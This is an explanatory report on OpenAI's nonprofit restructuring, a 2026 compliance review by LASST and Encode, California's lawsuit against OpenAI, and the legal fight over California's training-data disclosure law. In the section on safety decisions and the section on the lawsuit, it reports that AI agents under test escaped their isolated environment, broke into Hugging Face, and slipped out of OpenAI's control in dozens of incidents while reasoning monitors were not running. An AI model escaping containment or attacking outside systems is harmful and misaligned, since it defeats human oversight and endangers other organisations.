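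Whitmer said in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast recorded on November 4, 2025, that the size of this loss depends on how AGI arrives. If it transforms the economy suddenly, whoever controls it could gain enormous power and wealth, and the nonprofit has given up its exclusive claim. If AI improves gradually and its benefits spread through ordinary products, the loss matters less. Whitmer thought a sudden transformation likely enough that the loss "stings".

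Overlap between the two boards also weakens the nonprofit's power over the PBC's board. When the restructuring closed, every nonprofit director except Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, sat on both boards, so the people who could fire the PBC's directors were mostly those directors themselves. The agreement requires that one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, and that directors on both boards receive annual training, which the PBC's own compliance chief helps to provide. Whitmer would have preferred mostly separate boards.

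A listener suggested to 80,000 Hours that the deal might be better than the old structure, because the nonprofit no longer had full control in practice and the attorneys general were now paying attention. Whitmer called this "not a crazy reaction", though he would have preferred to hold OpenAI to its original purpose.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, also thought the nonprofit had never really controlled the business, but it drew the opposite conclusion and called the restructuring "impermissible". Its co-president, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory because there is no evidence" of it ever imposing its values on the business. Before the deal, Public Citizen had urged the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its assets to new charities.

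Weissman's claim is slightly overstated, because the nonprofit's board did fire Altman in 2023, though it soon took him back. Neither state showed any sign of wanting Public Citizen's remedy, which would have meant breaking up the charity at the center of one of the world's most valuable companies.

OpenAI did not accept that its plans were improper. In its May 15 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. The letter answered a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, and OpenAI said their legal arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". When it announced that the restructuring had closed, OpenAI emphasized the money, describing the nonprofit as well placed to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. It said little about the states' conditions.

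Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, inferred from the changes that the attorneys general had found the December plan unlawful, but neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's announcement contains such a finding. The documents record a negotiation, and California also gained an economic benefit from it, since the first term commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state. Whitmer mentioned press reports that California officials had taken seriously an implied threat by OpenAI to leave.

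### Who changed OpenAI's mind?

LASST says its work helped to change OpenAI's plan. On the podcast, Whitmer said the outcome "speaks to the power of somewhat scrappy resistance". Whitmer suggested that public support could have given the attorneys general the confidence to challenge a rich opponent, and that the coalition may have helped by explaining why ordinary questions of corporate governance mattered more in a company trying to build AGI. But Whitmer also said of the coalition's influence, "I don't think we'll ever really know".

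The timing fits LASST's claim but does not prove it. OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control on May 5, 2025, 18 days after the coalition's April letter. But Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review on October 9, 2024, eleven weeks before Whitmer signed Encode's motion, so LASST cannot have prompted it. *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (Law360, 2025) reports that Jennings disclosed the review in her own amicus brief in Musk's case. Whitmer credited Jennings with acting early.

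OpenAI may also have had its own reason to give the nonprofit more power. In February 2025, two months before the letter, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover bid by Musk. The coalition's November statement acknowledges this in a footnote and points out that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal to the PBC, the power to appoint and fire directors would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

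The official accounts do not single out LASST. Delaware's announcement attributes the May change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI said in May that it decided on the change after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general. "Civic leaders" could include LASST, but the phrase fits others at least as well.

Several other groups were active at the same time. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, campaigned for OpenAI's charitable assets to stay with the public. The petition that OpenAI's lawyers answered in May had reached Bonta on April 9, eight days before the Not for Private Gain letter. Former employees contributed inside knowledge and public credibility. In November, LASST and its allies thanked EyesOnOpenAI, the former employees, and the attorneys general and their staff.

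Musk's influence is harder to judge. Encode and Delaware filed briefs in his lawsuit, and the threat of a trial put pressure on OpenAI. But California declined to join the suit, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, and Musk's lawyer later criticized the states' agreement as "hastily arranged". The agreement did not give Musk what he wanted, which was to stop the restructuring altogether.

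The states' terms only partly met LASST's requests. In May the coalition asked mainly for a certificate that put the mission first in everything the PBC did, and it got this only for safety and security. It also wanted a majority of independent directors. The states required one for the PBC but let the PBC's board decide who counts as independent. The PBC must also supply the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the final say in a dispute. This partly meets the April request for a better-equipped board, but it does not guarantee the nonprofit its own staff.

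The attorneys general did not stop the restructuring, restore the nonprofit's direct management of the business or keep the profit caps. The coalition had asked for the removal of any director who had compromised the board's decision, but the terms do not remove anyone on those grounds.

Some of the matches are weak evidence of influence. A majority of independent directors, for example, is a common demand in corporate governance. The mission-only rule is more distinctive, and it resembles the certificate Whitmer described in May 2025. But Delaware had hired its own outside lawyers and financial advisers, who could have proposed the same rule.

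Whitmer also said that one of the states' agreements used the word "primacy", an unusual term that the coalition had used in its advocacy. The word is not in California's memorandum, but Delaware's announcement says that Jennings had sought "primacy" for the safety mission since her review began. If so, she had the aim before the coalition wrote to her. But the announcement dates from a year later, so her office could have borrowed the coalition's word for an aim it already had.

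LASST therefore most plausibly influenced the content of the deal, especially its focus on safety, and the attorneys general's willingness to hold out for it. The case that LASST preserved the nonprofit's control is much weaker, because Delaware was already investigating, other groups were making similar demands, and OpenAI had its own reasons to strengthen the nonprofit against Musk.

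## What has LASST done since the restructuring?

Since October 2025, LASST has mainly checked whether OpenAI keeps its promises to the attorneys general, and defended a California law that makes AI companies describe their training data.

### The compliance report

LASST and Encode published their main check, Not For Private Gain (2026), in September 2026. They went through 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements and compared each with public information, such as OpenAI's announcements, news reports and testimony from Musk's trial. They rated OpenAI as follows:

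| Rating | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; nonprofit's power to appoint and remove PBC directors; unchanged mission; published Charter; SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Nonprofit directors' duty to the mission; charitable assets in California; nonprofit's approval of major changes; SSC's oversight role; SSC chair's seat on the nonprofit's board only; meetings with the attorneys general; notice of major changes; training for directors on both boards |
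| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; staff and resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent PBC directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| Not yet due | 2 | A second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board; the first annual mission report |

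Thirteen of the 20 ratings are favorable, but eight of those mean only that LASST and Encode saw no sign of a breach. For example, the two groups presume that OpenAI's leaders are meeting the attorneys general, although nothing about the meetings is public. Most of the five firmer ratings concern things any outsider can check, such as whether the Charter is still on OpenAI's website.

### Safety decisions

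LASST and Encode doubt that OpenAI is following the mission-only rule for safety decisions, mostly because of an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

LASST and Encode argue that OpenAI could have foreseen and prevented the break-in. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI has tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests.

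They also criticize OpenAI's handling of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025. The framework contains no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, because OpenAI meant to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI then concluded that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, but it still had not added the safeguards.

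In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and California's AI safety law, SB 53. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a company breaks its own published framework. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI promises less in the new document than in its older Preparedness Framework. The older framework covers models used internally, while the new one mostly covers released models. The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model.

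All this is better evidence of carelessness than of a breach. The mission-only rule limits what directors may consider, and staff made most of the decisions LASST and Encode describe. The two groups don't identify any director who put investors ahead of safety, and they acknowledge they don't know whether the SSC had heard about the earlier escapes. OpenAI also accepted some delay for safety. It paused part of Astra's training and testing, and on August 18 it promised to update the Preparedness Framework. LASST and Encode gave it credit for that, but objected that the update should have come before a serious incident.

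The best evidence in OpenAI's favor is the testimony of Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, at Musk's trial in May. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. So the committee does use its power over releases, though Kolter didn't say when or why.

The power to delay a release would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during testing, before any release. The SSC can also require safety measures during development, but it has to learn of a problem in time to act.

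### Staff for the nonprofit

The PBC must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. LASST and Encode found no public evidence that the nonprofit has anyone whose job is to help it oversee the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those it announced work on grants and general operations. It had no chief executive, and every SSC member is a part-time director.

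At Musk's trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". LASST and Encode accept that the nonprofit does not need to do research, but they were troubled that Taylor described it without mentioning its duty to oversee the PBC.

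The SSC may be getting help that outsiders can't see. The PBC supplies support under a contract that OpenAI has not published, and PBC employees could be preparing material for the committee. This arrangement might satisfy the wording of the agreements, but the committee would then be relying on the people it is supposed to oversee.

LASST and Encode also thought the nonprofit was slow to spend money. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about 0.5% of a stake they valued at roughly $200 billion. A private foundation would have to pay out 5%.

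### Independent directors

The third possible breach is of the requirement that most of the PBC's directors be independent. The PBC had nine directors when LASST and Encode wrote. Only Altman works for OpenAI, so if independence just means not being in management, eight of the nine qualify.

LASST and Encode say that six of OpenAI's nine directors, including Altman, have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-center fund. David Vélez runs Nubank and Robin Vince runs BNY, both financial companies that are also OpenAI customers. If all these ties count, only three directors are independent. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI appointed Vélez and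 Vince in July, while considering a stock market listing in 2027.

This is probably the weakest of the three charges legally, because the states let the PBC's board decide which outside interests compromise a director's independence. The ties also vary in importance. Altman has invested in some of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. A bank that buys OpenAI's products, by contrast, may want new models quickly but also has good reason to want them safe. LASST and Encode asked OpenAI to say which directors it considers independent and what standard it applies.

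### What outsiders cannot see

Several of these questions would be easier to answer if OpenAI published more. It has not released the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The attorneys general may know much more than LASST does, since they can question OpenAI's leaders in private.

LASST and Encode want OpenAI to fill these gaps in its first annual mission report. Among other things, they asked whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, how the company would carry out its promise to stop competing and assist, and whether the nonprofit's powers would survive a stock market listing.

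The nonprofit's stake has already shrunk, from 26% to about 22% if the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 all went into new shares. Removing a director over the nonprofit's objection would then require about 86% of the other investors, down from about 90%.

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to publish the mission report, and it had not done so when LASST and Encode wrote. By the same deadline, it had to name a second director, in addition to Kolter, to serve on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. It appears to have done this early. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026) announced on September 9 that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He is an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). He did not join the PBC's board, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重*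 (2026).

Christiano adds technical expertise to the committee, but he is another director, and LASST and Encode wanted staff. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He thought the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is difficult while so much about OpenAI's oversight remains confidential.

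### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its PBC over the Hugging Face break-in. He accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI allegedly told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If so, LASST and Encode were judging OpenAI's compliance from a public record that omitted about two-thirds of the incidents.

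But Bonta's legal claims differ from LASST's. He relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by the public. Xinhua mentions no claim under the restructuring agreements. When Bonta announced those agreements in October 2025, he said his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

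Bonta may have had a practical reason to use other laws. To prove a breach of the mission-only rule, California would need evidence of what the PBC's directors considered, whereas its consumer-protection claims can rely on OpenAI's actions and public statements. The Unfair Competition Law also allows penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

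It is unclear whether LASST influenced the case. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September, the month LASST and Encode published their report. But OpenAI had already disclosed its role in the break-in on July 21, and an attack on another company by hundreds of AI agents was reason enough to investigate.

### xAI v. Bonta

LASST supports Bonta in a separate case, in which Musk's xAI is suing him to block a California law. LASST had earlier discovered that xAI had quietly dropped its benefit corporation status.

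The law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build it. The summary must cover 12 topics, including:

- the sources or owners of the data
- roughly how many data points there are
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
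- whether the developer used synthetic data, which is generated artificially

Developers do not have to release the data itself or their source code. The law has no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that California would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta is also using against OpenAI.

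xAI sued in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. It also argued that the law is too vague. But its most far-reaching argument is that California is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.

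### Three tests for compelled speech

The strength of that argument depends on which test the court applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. California would need a compelling reason for the law and would have to show that the law is closely tailored to that reason.

Courts more readily uphold laws that restrict commercial speech, such as advertising and product information. Under the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), such a law must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary.

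The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under *Zauderer*, a state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. The requirement must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

On March 4, 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. He was also inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he used the *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.

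Bernal wrote that under *Central Hudson*, xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not the likelihood it needed for a preliminary injunction. The ruling favored California, but its reasoning left the law vulnerable, which helps to explain why LASST got involved in the appeal. As in the COVID-origins cases, LASST was concerned with the judge's reasons as well as the result.

### LASST's argument

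LASST filed its brief with the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit on July 22, 2026. According to LASST, 28 others joined the brief, including Encode, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. California had filed its own brief a week earlier, also asking for a less demanding test.

The strongest point in LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) is that the Ninth Circuit held in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019) that *Zauderer* applies even when a disclosure law is not meant to prevent deception. That holding undercuts Bernal's reason for choosing the stricter test.

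LASST then argues that the disclosures meet *Zauderer*'s conditions because they are factual, and because xAI writes them itself and can add any context it likes. LASST compares them to the ingredients on a food label, and points out that xAI's side compared training data to ingredients at a hearing when arguing about trade secrets. xAI objects that it has no commercial reason to publish the information, and LASST replies that a tobacco company has no commercial reason to publish health warnings either.

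The precedent most helpful to xAI is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law requiring social media companies to explain how they moderated certain controversial kinds of content. LASST argues that this law forced companies to reveal opinions on political questions, while AB 2013 requires them to disclose only facts about a product.

This works for most of the 12 topics, but two concern purposes: how the data serves the purpose of the AI system, and why the developer cleaned or modified the data. LASST sees nothing controversial in why developers clean data. But a developer might remove material because it considers the material hateful or false, and explaining that could come close to expressing the kind of opinions at issue in *X Corp.* The comparison with food labels is also imperfect, because AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the sources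 or owners of the data, while a list of ingredients does not usually name the suppliers.

On the law's burden, LASST argues that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). But xAI's data summary names only broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI. If California insisted on more detail, xAI would have a stronger argument that the law harms its business.

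LASST also told the court that the law serves purposes besides helping consumers choose, including privacy, public health and the prevention of child sexual exploitation. Researchers have found child sexual abuse material in AI training data, so parents may reasonably want to know what a chatbot was trained on.

### What the ruling could change

The Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. LASST's brief suggests one limit: a state can require a company to disclose facts but not opinions.

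The judges are deciding only whether to block the law temporarily, but their reasoning could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. If the court applied strict scrutiny and found that AB 2013 failed it, almost any disclosure law could be at risk. Even the intermediate test would give companies stronger grounds to sue and delay new rules. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would probably weaken other laws less.

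LASST's Ben Rashkovich told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably" while AI advances. Rashkovich expected the courts to favor California. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined the brief, thought xAI's chances were "probably pretty low".

The court could also uphold some of the requirements and block others. On November 9, it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Under a similar ruling on AB 2013, developers might have to describe their data but not explain why they chose or changed it.
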